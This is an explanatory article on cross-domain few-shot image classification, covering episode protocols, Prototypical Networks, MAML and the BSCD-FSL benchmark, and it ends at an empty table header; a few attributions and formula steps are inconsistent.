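# Few-shot learning across domains: how accuracy falls when training and test data differ

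## What a few-shot learner is and what changes when the domain changes

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with recognising new categories from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary neural-network image classifier needs hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures of each category. Many categories, such as a rare skin disease or aircraft wreckage in satellite images, have too few. A few-shot learner first trains on other categories that have plenty of labelled images, then applies what it learned to the new ones. Most research has taken both sets of categories from a single collection of images. In practice, the plentiful images tend to be everyday photographs and the scarce ones something else, such as X-rays, and accuracy then drops. Researchers call the task cross-domain few-shot learning when the two sets of images differ in this way.

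### The episode

Researchers score a few-shot learner on many small tests called episodes. To build an episode, they pick five categories at random from a pool that the learner has not trained on, for instance five bird species, and draw 20 images of each. Five images per species, with their labels, form the support set. These 25 images are the only labeled examples of the five species that the learner gets. The other 15 per species form the query set, 75 images whose labels the researchers withhold. The learner assigns every query image to one of the five species, and its accuracy is the share it gets right, which would average 20% if it guessed at random.

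This is a 5-way 5-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K support images of each. With M query images per class, an episode holds N(K + M) images, in the notation of *SRasP* (Li, Fang and Xue, 2026). Here that is 5 × (5 + 15) = 100 images. The most common settings are 5-way 1-shot and 5-way 5-shot, though some later benchmarks vary the size from episode to episode.

Accuracy on a single episode is an unreliable measure of a learner because episodes vary in difficulty. Five kinds of sparrow are harder to tell apart than a sparrow, an owl, a duck, a heron and a gull, and a blurred support image can lower accuracy on a whole class. The reported figure is therefore an average over several hundred episodes. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used 600 and reported a 95% confidence interval of ±0.66 percentage points for 5-shot tasks on everyday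 photographs. That implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between single episodes, so an average over ten episodes would have been accurate only to within about 5 points. Even with 600 episodes, a gap of less than about one point between two learners tested on separate random sets of episodes could be due to chance.

The protocol has barely changed since. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used 16 query images per class and again 600 episodes. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) uses 15 query images, with 800 episodes for 1-shot tasks and 400 for 5-shot tasks. It tests the two variants it compares on the same episodes, which removes much of the noise from the difference between them.

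### miniImageNet

The standard training collection is miniImageNet, introduced in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). It has 100 classes chosen at random from ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, with 600 colour images per class at 84 × 84 pixels. Vinyals and colleagues wanted it to be harder than the toy datasets of the time but still fit in a computer's memory. They trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Most later work follows *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning* (Ravi and Larochelle, 2017), which uses a different 100 classes, split 64/16/20. The 64 base classes, with 38,400 images, are for training. The 16 validation classes are used only to monitor progress, for example to decide when to stop training. The test episodes are drawn from the 20 novel classes, which can be combined into 15,504 different sets of five.

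Two 64/16/20 splits can put different classes in each part. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) sorts the classes by ImageNet identifier and divides the list after the 64th and 80th classes, which gives a different assignment from the usual one. Its network was pretrained on ImageNet, so the held-out classes may not have been new to it, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

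Base and novel classes never overlap in the standard split, but they come from the same collection. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, point out that the 100 classes are similar. The classes include house finch and robin, meerkat and ferret, and catamaran and yawl, and the photographs share colours, textures and backgrounds. A learner trained on the base classes has therefore seen 38,400 labelled images very similar to those in the test. They argue that this undermines the premise of few-shot learning, that relevant labelled data are scarce.

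### How the learners work

The main learners all contain a feature extractor, a network *f* that turns an image into numbers, usually a single vector. If training goes well, *f* maps images of the same class close together, even for classes that were not in the training data. The learners differ in how they train *f* and how they use the support set.

Vinyals and colleagues proposed training on episodes as well as testing on them, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". In each training episode, the program draws a few base classes and splits some of their images into a support set and a query set. The network predicts the query labels, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Repeating the test procedure during training in this way is called meta-learning. Chen and colleagues ran 40,000 training episodes for 5-shot tasks and 60,000 for 1-shot. The training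 and test conditions need not match exactly. Snell and colleagues got better results on 5-way 5-shot tests by training on 20 classes at a time instead of 5, perhaps because the network learns finer distinctions from the harder task.

**Prototypical Networks**, the method of Snell and colleagues, reduce each class to one point. The prototype of class *k* is the mean of the feature vectors of its support images,

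$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_k} f(x_i),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of support images of that class. A query image *x* then gets a probability for each class that shrinks with its distance from the prototype:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-d(f(x),c_k))}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d(f(x),c_j))}.$$

Here *d* is the squared Euclidean distance, and the formula is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

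Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and take a 3-way 2-shot task. Class A has support vectors (0, 1) and (2, 1), class B has (3, 0) and (3, 2), and class C has (0, 3) and (2, 3). The prototypes are (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3). A query image has the vector (1.8, 1.2). Its squared distance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 from A's prototype, 1.48 from B's and 3.88 from C's. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.507, 0.228 and 0.021, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 30% and 3%, so the learner predicts A. During training, if A were correct, the loss would be −ln 0.67, about 0.40, and the next update would shift the weights of *f* to reduce it.

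With squared Euclidean distance, the rule is a linear classifier, as Snell and colleagues show by expanding the square. In the example, the border between A and B is the straight line where the first coordinate equals 2, halfway between the prototypes. Any nonlinearity that a hard problem needs has to come from *f*.

**Matching Networks**, the earlier method of Vinyals and colleagues, keep every support image separate. The prediction is a weighted vote,

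$$\hat y=\sum_i a(x,x_i)\,y_i,$$

in which each support image $x_i$ votes for its own label $y_i$. The weight *a* is a softmax over the cosine similarities between the query vector and the support vectors. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. On the same six support vectors this changes the answer. The query (1.8, 1.2) points in exactly the direction of (3, 2), a B image, and the votes come out at 32% for A, 37% for B and 31% for C. The three figures are close together because cosines lie between −1 and 1, too narrow a range for a softmax to separate well, and Chen and colleagues multiply them by a constant for that reason. In a real system *f* would have trained under the cosine rule and would have placed the vectors differently. Vinyals and colleagues also describe a fuller version in which the vector for each image depends on the rest of the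 support set. With one support image per class and the same distance measure, Matching and Prototypical Networks are the same method.

Both methods fix the measure of distance in advance, but Sung, Yang and colleagues (2017) train it in *Learning to Compare*. The feature extractor in their **Relation Network** outputs a stack of small two-dimensional maps. For each class, the model adds up the support images' maps, stacks the sum on top of the query's maps and passes the result through a second small network, the relation module, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 when query and class match and towards 0 otherwise. Each class gets one score, however many support images it has, and the model assigns the query to the class with the highest score.

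None of these three methods changes any weights at test time. **MAML**, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, does. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for starting weights θ from which a few ordinary training steps on a small support set give a good classifier. For each training task the algorithm computes the loss on the support examples and takes a step downhill:

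$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta).$$

It then measures how well the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ do on fresh examples from the same task, adds up those losses over a batch of tasks and moves the *starting* weights to reduce the total:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

Here α and β are step sizes. *How to train your MAML* (2018) calls the two updates by their usual names, the inner loop and the outer loop. At test time only the inner loop runs, on the 25 support images.

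The outer step takes a lot of computation because $\theta_i'$ depends on θ, so the program has to differentiate through the inner step. For example, if a model has a single weight that starts at θ = 0, the task's loss is (θ − 1)² and α = 0.1, the inner step moves the weight to 0.2. The slope of the loss there is −1.6. The new weight changes 0.8 times as much as the old one, so the gradient for the outer step is 0.8 × −1.6 = −1.28. A first-order version of MAML leaves out the factor of 0.8. Finn and colleagues found that it scored almost the same on miniImageNet and ran about a third faster.

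The last approach does without episodes in training. Chen and colleagues call it the **Baseline**, and it is plain transfer learning. They train the feature extractor together with a linear classifier on all the base classes at once, in the ordinary way, then discard the classifier and freeze the extractor. For each test episode they train a new linear layer on the support set, for 100 iterations with four images at a time. Their **Baseline++** replaces the linear layer, in both stages, with one that compares angles. Each class *j* has a weight vector $w_j$, and its score for an image is the cosine similarity

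$$s_j=\frac{f(x)^\top w_j}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert},$$

multiplied by a scale that the network learns and then passed through a softmax. Since only direction counts, training pulls the features of a class into a tight bundle around its weight vector, which then serves much as a prototype does. Chen and colleagues note that the cosine classifier itself was not their invention.

### What a change of domain is

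Replacing the 20 novel classes of miniImageNet with bird species, types of land seen from a satellite, skin lesions or findings on chest X-rays changes the classes and the images together. Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, give definitions that keep the two apart. A domain is a joint distribution *P* over images *X* and labels *Y*, which is to say a statement of how likely each pairing of an image with a label is. Ignoring the labels leaves the marginal distribution $P_X$, the probabilities of the images alone. The base classes come from a source domain *s* and the novel classes from a target domain *t*. Cross-domain few-shot learning is the case in which

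$$P_{X_s}\neq P_{X_t}\quad\text{and}\quad Y_s\cap Y_t=\varnothing,$$

so that the images follow different distributions and the two sets of labels have no member in common.

Ordinary few-shot learning meets only the second condition. The learner trains on 64 classes of miniImageNet and is tested on 20 others, with pictures of the same kind. Domain adaptation, an older field, meets only the first. The learner might train on photographs of certain birds and then have to recognise the same birds in drawings. The labels carry over, and there are usually plenty of target images, though they are often unlabelled. Going from miniImageNet to chest X-rays meets both conditions. None of the learner's old labels applies, the images look nothing like those it trained on, and it has only 25 of them to learn from.

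Papers do not agree on what "domain" means. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Recognition*, follow an older convention from transfer learning in which a domain is only the input space and its marginal distribution, and labels belong to the "task". The three cases are the same under either definition. Taken literally, both definitions make every few-shot problem cross-domain, because photographs of yawls and photographs of robins do not follow the same distribution. In practice, researchers treat the condition as a matter of degree. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues write $P_{src}(X)\approx P_{tgt}(X)$ for training and test classes from one dataset, and Chen and colleagues describe the same case as having a minor domain shift. A new dataset does not guarantee a new domain either. Some studies treat miniImageNet and tieredImageNet as two sources, although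 both come from ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues sort the genuine cross-domain cases by why the images differ. In fine-grained transfer, the target classes are subdivisions of source classes, as when a learner trained on everyday objects has to tell bird species apart, and the images are still ordinary colour photographs. Other targets differ in artistic style, such as sketches and paintings, or in how the images are made, such as satellite pictures and X-rays. Birds and X-rays both count as cross-domain targets for a learner trained on miniImageNet, but bird photographs are much closer to its training images.

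In the strictest form of the problem, which Li and colleagues call single-source, the learner sees one source dataset and no target data during training. The feature extractor, the relation module and MAML's starting weights are therefore trained only on photographs before being applied to X-rays, and the support set is the only data available to correct them. Vinyals and colleagues warned in 2016 that their method would stop working once the test tasks differed greatly from the training tasks.

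## How far accuracy falls when a learner trained on miniImageNet is tested elsewhere

In 2019, Chen and colleagues trained Matching Networks and five other learners on miniImageNet and tested them on photographs of birds. With five labelled images per species, Matching Networks classified 53% of the query images correctly, compared with 84% when trained on other bird species. Accuracy fell least for the Baseline, which does no few-shot training.

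### From everyday photographs to birds

CUB is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Chen and colleagues split the species at random into 100 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They trained each learner once on the 100 training species and once on miniImageNet, then tested both versions on the same 50 test species. The difference between the two scores is therefore the accuracy lost by training on miniImageNet instead of birds. Every learner used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, as its feature extractor. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent, averaged over 600 episodes.

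| Learner | miniImageNet to miniImageNet | CUB to CUB | miniImageNet to CUB | Loss on CUB (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.27 | 82.85 | 65.57 | 17.28 |
| Baseline++ | 75.68 | 83.58 | 62.04 | 21.54 |
| Prototypical Networks | 73.68 | 86.64 | 62.02 | 24.62 |
| Relation Network | 69.83 | 84.05 | 57.71 | 26.34 |
| Matching Networks | 68.88 | 84.45 | 53.07 | 31.38 |
| MAML | 65.72 | 83.47 | 51.34 | 32.13 |

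The loss looks much smaller when the cross-domain score is compared with the miniImageNet score instead of the score of a learner trained on birds. It appears to be 11.7 points instead of 24.6 for Prototypical Networks, and 8.7 instead of 17.3 for the Baseline. But this compares scores on two different tests, and learners trained and tested on birds score higher than learners trained and tested on miniImageNet.

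When the learners train and test on birds, the best and worst are less than four points apart, and the Baseline comes last. When they train on miniImageNet and test on birds, the spread is 14 points and the Baseline comes first. Its lead of 3.5 points over Baseline++ and Prototypical Networks is well outside the confidence intervals of about ±0.7. Chen and colleagues see a trend across these two tests and a third, on miniImageNet's own novel classes, which they place in the middle. The Baseline ranks second of six on that test, where the classes lie further apart than bird species do in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy.

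The meta-learners lost to the Baseline in the bird test despite an advantage. Chen and colleagues trained the Baseline for a fixed 400 passes through the data, but for each meta-learner they kept the stage of training that scored best on the validation classes, which in this cross-domain test were 50 species of bird. They could not have selected the stage this way without target data before the test.

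Part of meta-learning's lead in earlier work came from comparison with weak baselines. Earlier papers had reported 51.04% on miniImageNet for a baseline of this kind with a four-layer feature extractor. Chen and colleagues added random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images and got 62.53% with an extractor of the same size, against 62.71% for MAML and 66.60% for the Relation Network. A deeper extractor also helped the Baseline on CUB, where it reached 64.16% with four layers, 11 points behind the weakest meta-learner, but nearly closed the gap with ResNet-18.

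They attribute the reversal to the fact that a meta-learner trains only on support sets from one dataset, so it never learns to adapt to a different kind of support set. The Baseline instead trains a new classifier on whatever images it is given. They suggest that Baseline++ does worse than the Baseline because pulling the features of each class close together during training makes them less adaptable, but they did not test this separately.

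### Adapting the meta-learners at test time

If the Baseline wins because it trains on the support set, letting the other methods do the same should help them. Chen and colleagues tried this differently for each method. For Matching and Prototypical Networks, they dropped the distance rule and trained a new linear classifier, as the Baseline does. For MAML, they raised the number of update steps at test time from a few to 100. The Relation Network has no single feature vector to attach a classifier to, so they split the five support images of each class into three to learn from and two to check against, and trained the relation module on that split for 100 rounds.

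Matching Networks and MAML improved significantly, most of all in the test on birds, while the Relation Network gained less. Prototypical Networks could lose accuracy when training and test data were similar. Their feature extractor is trained to place images close to their class mean, and replacing the distance rule with a newly trained classifier loses the benefit of that training.

The authors conclude that these methods trail the Baseline because they lack adaptation. The gains of Matching Networks and MAML support this, since their training did not change. But the experiment does not show how much of the deficit comes from the features themselves.

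### From birds to everyday photographs

Devos and Grossglauser (2019), in *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification*, studied the reverse direction, training on all 200 bird species and testing on the everyday objects in miniImageNet's usual 20 novel classes. They used ResNet-10, a shortened ResNet-18, with four methods that classify by distance. One was their own Regression Network, which represents a class by all the weighted sums of its support vectors and scores a query by its distance from the nearest such sum.

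Prototypical Networks scored 73.77% on miniImageNet when trained on it and 53.58% when trained only on the bird images of CUB, a loss of 20 points. With the same network, their accuracy on CUB fell from 85.70% when trained on birds to 59.22% when trained on miniImageNet, a loss of 26 points. Across the four methods, the loss was 17 to 25 points on miniImageNet and 25 to 31 points on CUB. The Relation Network lost the most accuracy from training on birds, ending at 45.27%, and the Regression Network did best in both directions.

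Compared with learners trained on the test dataset, a network trained only on birds loses less accuracy on the general objects in miniImageNet than a network trained on miniImageNet loses on birds. All four methods scored 4 to 9 points lower going from birds to objects than from objects to birds, but miniImageNet is the harder test even for learners trained on it. Devos and Grossglauser were struck by how well the features transferred.

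The number of training images does not explain the losses. In the test on birds, learners trained on miniImageNet had 60,000 images from all 100 of its classes, while those trained on birds had about 5,900 images from 100 species. Every method still scored at least 24 points lower when trained on miniImageNet. These experiments did not include Baseline, so they give no evidence on whether transfer learning also does best when learners train on birds and are tested on objects.

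### BSCD-FSL: four targets that look less and less like photographs

CUB and miniImageNet both consist of ordinary colour photographs. Guo and colleagues argued that much of what a learner gains from one is therefore useful on the other, and that methods that work on bird photographs may fail on satellite or medical images. To test this, they built the Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning (BSCD-FSL), a benchmark in which the learner is trained on miniImageNet and tested on four other datasets. The class and image counts below come from *IPEC* (2026), a paper on a test-time method.

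- CropDiseases: 43,456 photographs of crop plants in 38 classes.
- EuroSAT: 27,000 satellite images in 10 classes of land use and land cover.
- ISIC: 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions in 7 classes, among them melanoma, ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi) and basal cell carcinoma.
- ChestX: 25,847 chest X-rays in 7 classes of disease, drawn from a much larger hospital collection.

Guo and colleagues order the four target datasets by similarity to miniImageNet, using three yes-or-no criteria: whether the images have perspective (near things look larger than distant ones), whether they show natural scenes, and whether they are in colour. CropDiseases meets all three and differs from miniImageNet mainly in being specialised. EuroSAT has no perspective, because a satellite looks straight down. ISIC has neither perspective nor natural scenes, and ChestX also lacks colour. *Interpretable Cross-Domain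 Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) still uses these criteria to describe the four targets. The criteria rank the datasets but do not measure the distances between them, so the step from EuroSAT to ISIC could be bigger or smaller than the step from ISIC to ChestX.

All the learners use ResNet-10. The tests are 5-way with 5, 20 or 50 support images per class, and every method is tested on the same 600 episodes. ISIC and ChestX have only seven classes each, which allows 21 different sets of five. The narrow confidence intervals, often around half a point, therefore show how precisely the tests estimate average accuracy over random draws of images from the same few diseases. They are little help in predicting how a learner would do on other skin lesions.

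The benchmark includes a control that the experiments on birds lack, a ResNet-10 with random weights. A linear classifier trained on the support set classifies the network's output vectors. Any accuracy above the 20% expected by chance comes from the support images and whatever the untrained network preserves, such as overall colour and texture. In the table of 5-way 5-shot accuracy below, "frozen" is the Baseline's procedure, in which only a new linear classifier learns from the support set. "Fine-tuned" means all the layers train on the support set too.

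| Target | Random weights | Prototypical Networks | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 69.68 | 79.72 | 87.48 | 89.25 |
| EuroSAT | 58.00 | 73.29 | 75.69 | 79.08 |
| ISIC | 37.91 | 39.57 | 43.56 | 48.11 |
| ChestX | 21.80 | 24.05 | 25.35 | 25.97 |
| Average | 46.85 | 54.16 | 58.02 | 60.60 |

Accuracy falls in the predicted order in every column, including the one for the random network. That network was never trained on photographs, so a change of domain cannot explain its decline, and some of the drop from crops to X-rays must come from the difficulty of the tasks. BSCD-FSL includes no learners trained on crops or X-rays, so its results cannot be used to calculate the loss from changing domain on each target, as Chen and colleagues did for birds.

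Comparison with the random network also shows how little pre-training adds on the hardest targets. Prototypical Networks beat the random network by 15 points on EuroSAT but by only 1.7 on ISIC, which is about the margin of error. Fine-tuning does better on ISIC, 10 points above the random network. On ChestX, even fine-tuning is only 4 points above the random network and 6 points above guessing. Extra labels can help more than pre-training. With 20 images per class, the random network reached 83.41% on CropDiseases, more than the meta-trained Prototypical Networks reached with five.

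Fine-tuning all the layers beat the frozen network in 11 of the 12 combinations of target and support size. The exception was ChestX with 50 images per class. The gain was largest on ISIC, where it grew from 4.6 points with five images per class to 9.1 with 50. Before this, researchers had usually worried that adjusting a whole network on a few dozen images would make it overfit, memorising the support set and doing worse on new images.

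More labels also widened the gap between fine-tuning and meta-learning. Averaged over the four targets, the accuracy of Prototypical Networks rose from 54.2% with five images per class to 62.0% with 20, but only to 63.2% with 50. Fine-tuning rose from 60.6% to 68.4% to 72.6% with the same numbers of images. Prototypical Networks reduce each class to one mean vector, so extra images can only make that mean more accurate.

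Guo and colleagues took a network trained on miniImageNet in the ordinary way and classified with class means, as Prototypical Networks do, but with cosine similarity in place of Euclidean distance. With five images per class this averaged 60.8%, about the same as fine-tuning with a linear classifier and 6.7 points above the meta-trained Prototypical Networks. Classifying by class means therefore loses little accuracy when labels are few, and the deficit of Prototypical Networks seems to come mostly from the episodic training of the feature extractor. Some of the 6.7 points may come from fine-tuning on the support set, since the test belongs to the fine-tuning experiments, but the frozen network beats Prototypical Networks by 3.9 points without any fine-tuning. With 50 images per class, class means fell behind the linear classifier, 69.8% to 72.6%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a single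 centre no longer describing a class well when there are that many examples.

### Checking the headline averages

Guo and colleagues summarise each method by averaging its accuracy over the four targets and three support sizes, 12 results in all.

| Method | Reported average (%) |
|---|---|
| MAML | 38.75 |
| Matching Networks | 50.21 |
| Random weights | 53.99 |
| Relation Network | 54.48 |
| MetaOptNet | 57.35 |
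| Prototypical Networks | 59.78 |
| Frozen | 64.24 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 67.23 |
| Fine-tuned, last layer | 67.41 |

The older Prototypical Networks beat MetaOptNet, a meta-learner that fits a linear classifier to each support set. In the same study, feature-wise transformation, a technique designed for cross-domain tests, lowered the average accuracy of each of the three methods it was combined with.

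The average accuracy of 38.75% for MAML is misleading because missing results were counted as zero. MAML ran out of memory with 50 images per class, so it has only eight of the 12 results. These add up to 464.95, which gives 38.75% when divided by 12 but 58.1% when divided by eight. Prototypical Networks, the best meta-learner on this benchmark, also average 58.1% on the same eight. On CUB, MAML had been the worst of the six methods.

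Matching Networks score below the random network overall, a result the paper highlights, but almost the whole gap comes from the tests with 50 images per class. With five images per class, Matching Networks reach 47.5% and the random network 46.8%. With 20, Matching Networks reach 55.7% and the random network 56.3%. Going from 20 to 50 images lowers the accuracy of Matching Networks from 77.10% to 54.44% on EuroSAT and from 76.38% to 58.53% on CropDiseases. More examples should not make a task harder, so something in the method or its training failed at that size. The paper does not explain the drop. The safer conclusion is that Matching Networks gained almost nothing from training on miniImageNet when labels were few.

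The abstract gives meta-learning's deficit against simple fine-tuning as 12.8% average accuracy. This figure is almost certainly relative to the Prototypical Networks score rather than a difference in percentage points, because fine-tuning the last layer scored 67.41% and Prototypical Networks 59.78%, and 67.41 divided by 59.78 is 1.128. The gap between Prototypical Networks and full fine-tuning is 7.45 points. An earlier version of the paper, Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), *A New Benchmark for Evaluation of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, supports this reading. It reports that a combination of several pre-trained models, which averaged 68.69%, improved on the best meta-learner by 14.9% and on the best single fine-tuned model by 1.9%. Both figures match the ratios of the scores, whereas the differences are 8.9 and 1.3 points.

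A gap of 7.45 points is still large, and the same method leads on all four targets. The frozen network already beats Prototypical Networks by 4.46 points, so more than half of the advantage exists before any layer of the pre-trained network is changed.

### How general the reversal is

Ordinary pre-training followed by some training on the support set beat meta-learning in cross-domain experiments on birds and on BSCD-FSL, but it does not always win when the dataset changes. Chen and colleagues trained the six methods on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, leaving out the Latin letters, and tested them on handwritten English letters and digits. With one example per class, the four meta-learners scored between 70% and 76% and the two baselines about 64%. With five examples, all six were within three points of one another, and the Relation Network was slightly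 ahead. Chen and colleagues attributed the baselines' weak 1-shot results to overfitting, because they had trained without altered copies of the images. The networks were also only four layers deep, which may have affected the results.

Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, tried to explain the reversal by comparing the methods' training objectives. Ordinary pre-training optimizes features to classify well without further adaptation. MAML optimizes only the accuracy after a few steps of adaptation, so its starting weights can be poor as long as those steps repair them. The steps do so on familiar kinds of task but may not on unfamiliar ones, which leaves the learner with its poor starting features.

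To test this, they froze each trained network, gave it a new output layer covering all the test classes at once, trained that layer on 60% of the images and scored it on the other 40%. The score measures how well the features separate unfamiliar classes when labels are plentiful. They compared MAML, Reptile (a related method) and fine-tuning at three network sizes, from miniImageNet to CUB, from CUB to miniImageNet and within each dataset. The networks trained by fine-tuning scored highest every time.

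The link from those features to few-shot accuracy is weaker. For fine-tuning from miniImageNet to CUB, networks with better features also tended to do better on 1-shot tasks, with a correlation of 0.71. For MAML, the correlation was −0.85 from miniImageNet to CUB but +0.90 from CUB to miniImageNet, so feature quality cannot be the whole explanation. These correlations pool only three sizes of network and, according to the paper, need to be treated with great care.

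Meta-learning also does better when it starts from a pre-trained network. Chen and colleagues had trained every learner from random weights. Li and colleagues list a method that pre-trains a ResNet-10 on miniImageNet, then meta-trains a graph neural network on top of it to pass information between the support and query images. Without any fine-tuning, this method averages 60.2% on the four BSCD-FSL targets in 5-shot tests, about the same as the 60.6% of plain fine-tuning. The poor meta-learning results of 2019 and 2020 seem to apply to meta-learning from scratch rather than to meta-learning in general, at least on images.

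Later work has kept the setup of these experiments. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026), for example, compares methods using a ResNet-10 pre-trained only on miniImageNet and tested on targets that include the four BSCD-FSL datasets and CUB. Accuracy with this network has risen, but the targets rank in the same order. With the method of Li and colleagues and fine-tuning, 5-shot accuracy is now 96.80% on CropDiseases, 92.03% on EuroSAT, 55.90% on ISIC and 27.86% on ChestX. This is 13 points above the original fine-tuning result on EuroSAT, but less than two points above it on ChestX. On CUB, accuracy is 72.37%, which is 9 points below the plain Baseline with a ResNet-10 trained on birds.

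## Separating the distance between domains from the difficulty of the target task

A network trained on miniImageNet and fine-tuned on the support set scores about 26% on chest X-rays and 89% on crop diseases. Accuracy may be lower on the X-rays because they look less like photographs, or because the seven chest conditions are hard to tell apart from five examples each, whatever the learner trained on beforehand. The low score of Guo and colleagues' random network shows that difficulty plays some part, but not how much. Separating the two explanations requires a measure of distance that does not depend on accuracy, and the accuracy of a learner trained on the target's own kind of data. Kim and colleagues (2022) calculated both for eight target datasets in *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*.

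### Distance as the cost of moving one dataset onto another

Cui, Song and colleagues (2018) devised the distance measure in an earlier paper, *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, to choose training data for networks that would later have to recognise bird species, dog breeds or car models. They treat transfer as moving the source images to where the target images lie, with each image's position given by its feature vector. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest total distance the images must move to turn one collection into the other.

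Moving images one at a time would take too much computation, so Cui and colleagues replace each class with its prototype and weight it by its share of the dataset's images. If $d_{ij}$ is the Euclidean distance between the prototypes of source class *i* and target class *j*, then

$$\mathrm{EMD}=\min_{f}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{similarity}=\exp(-0.01\times\mathrm{EMD}).$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the share of all images moved from source class *i* to target class *j*. The shares moved out of each source class must add up to that class's share of the source images, and the shares moved into each target class to that class's share of the target images.

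Suppose two base classes, A and B, and two novel classes, C and D, have equal numbers of images. The distances are 10 from A to C, 30 from A to D, 20 from B to C and 15 from B to D. Matching all of A to C and all of B to D gives the smallest average distance, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5, compared with 25 for the opposite matching. The similarity is therefore exp(−0.125), or 0.88. If A held 70% of the source images, only 50% could be matched to C, and the other 20% would have to be matched to D. The average distance would rise to 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 15 = 15.5, and the similarity would fall to 0.86.

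Cui and colleagues deliberately left the number of source images out of the formula, because transfer improves only with the logarithm of the amount of training data, and they reasoned that size matters little once a source is as large as ImageNet.

The result also depends on the network that produces the features. Cui and colleagues used one trained on JFT, a collection of photographs that Google has not released, so Oh and colleagues used a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) suggests producing the features with the source model, which may reflect the transfer more precisely.

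There is some evidence that a nearer source helps. On CUB, networks pre-trained on iNaturalist, which covers 5,089 species, did much better than networks pre-trained on ImageNet. On a dataset of dog breeds, the ImageNet networks did better. Cui and colleagues attribute this to iNaturalist having more birds that resemble those in CUB, and ImageNet having more dogs. They then ranked every source class by its similarity to the target, pre-trained only on the most similar ones, and beat ordinary ImageNet pre-training on several datasets of this kind. But all of these datasets contained photographs, and the networks had thousands of labelled target images for fine-tuning.

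The measure can also give odd results. *Leveraging Normalization Layer in Adapters With Progressive Learning and Adaptive Distillation* (2023) ranks twelve datasets by their similarity to ImageNet, with 0.02 in the formula instead of 0.01. Flower photographs come eleventh, behind hand-drawn sketches, handwritten characters and handwritten digits. Part of the reason may be that the measure matches every source class to target classes, including dogs, trucks and furniture. A flower dataset can therefore be close to ImageNet's few flower classes and still be far away on average. Those few nearby classes may matter more for learning than the average distance.

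### Difficulty as the accuracy of a learner with no distance to cross

To measure few-shot difficulty, Oh and colleagues train a network on 20% of the target dataset, with labels, and test it on 600 episodes drawn from the other 80%. They convert the 5-way 5-shot accuracy, in percent, into

$$\mathrm{difficulty}=\exp(-0.01\times\mathrm{accuracy}).$$

With a ResNet-18, accuracy is 39.19% on ChestX and 99.51% on CropDiseases, so their difficulties, calculated as exp(−accuracy), are 0.676 and 0.370. Guessing would give exp(−0.2), or 0.819, so 5-way difficulties range from about 0.37 to 0.82. The accuracies are easier to read, and the exponential only reverses and rescales them.

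The split is by image, so the test episodes contain classes from training. ChestX and ISIC would be hard to split by class, since each has only seven. The accuracy therefore measures performance on a kind of image and on classes that the network has already trained on.

On ChestX, a ResNet-10 trained on miniImageNet scores 27.01% in this study. The same network trained on about 5,200 labelled X-rays of the same diseases scores 36.59%. Removing the change of domain therefore adds less than 10 points, and the network still gets nearly two thirds of the X-rays wrong. As a rough estimate, most of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the task, at least for a network of this size with this many labels.

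Oh and colleagues describe the accuracy of the target-trained network as an empirical upper bound, but a network trained on other data can exceed it. On CUB, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet scores 83.93%, while the one trained on 20% of CUB scores 64.03%. That 20% is about 2,350 images, or 12 per species. The Baseline of Chen and colleagues reached 82.85% on birds after training on about 5,900 images of other species, and ImageNet has about 59 classes of birds. So the difficulty score for CUB partly reflects how few bird pictures the network had, and a larger set of X-rays might raise the figure for ChestX as well. Oh and colleagues found the same ranking of the eight targets with three different random 20% samples, but this does not test the effect of sample size.

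### Eight targets on two scales

Oh and colleagues added four datasets to the four in BSCD-FSL: Places (scenes such as bedrooms and streets), CUB, Cars (196 models of car) and Plantae (69 kinds of plant). The table lists them by distance from miniImageNet. The other figures are 5-way 5-shot accuracies in percent for a ResNet-10, frozen after pre-training, with a new linear classifier trained on each support set.

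| Target | EMD from miniImageNet | Trained on miniImageNet | Trained on 20% of target, with labels | Shortfall (points) | Trained on 20% of target, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
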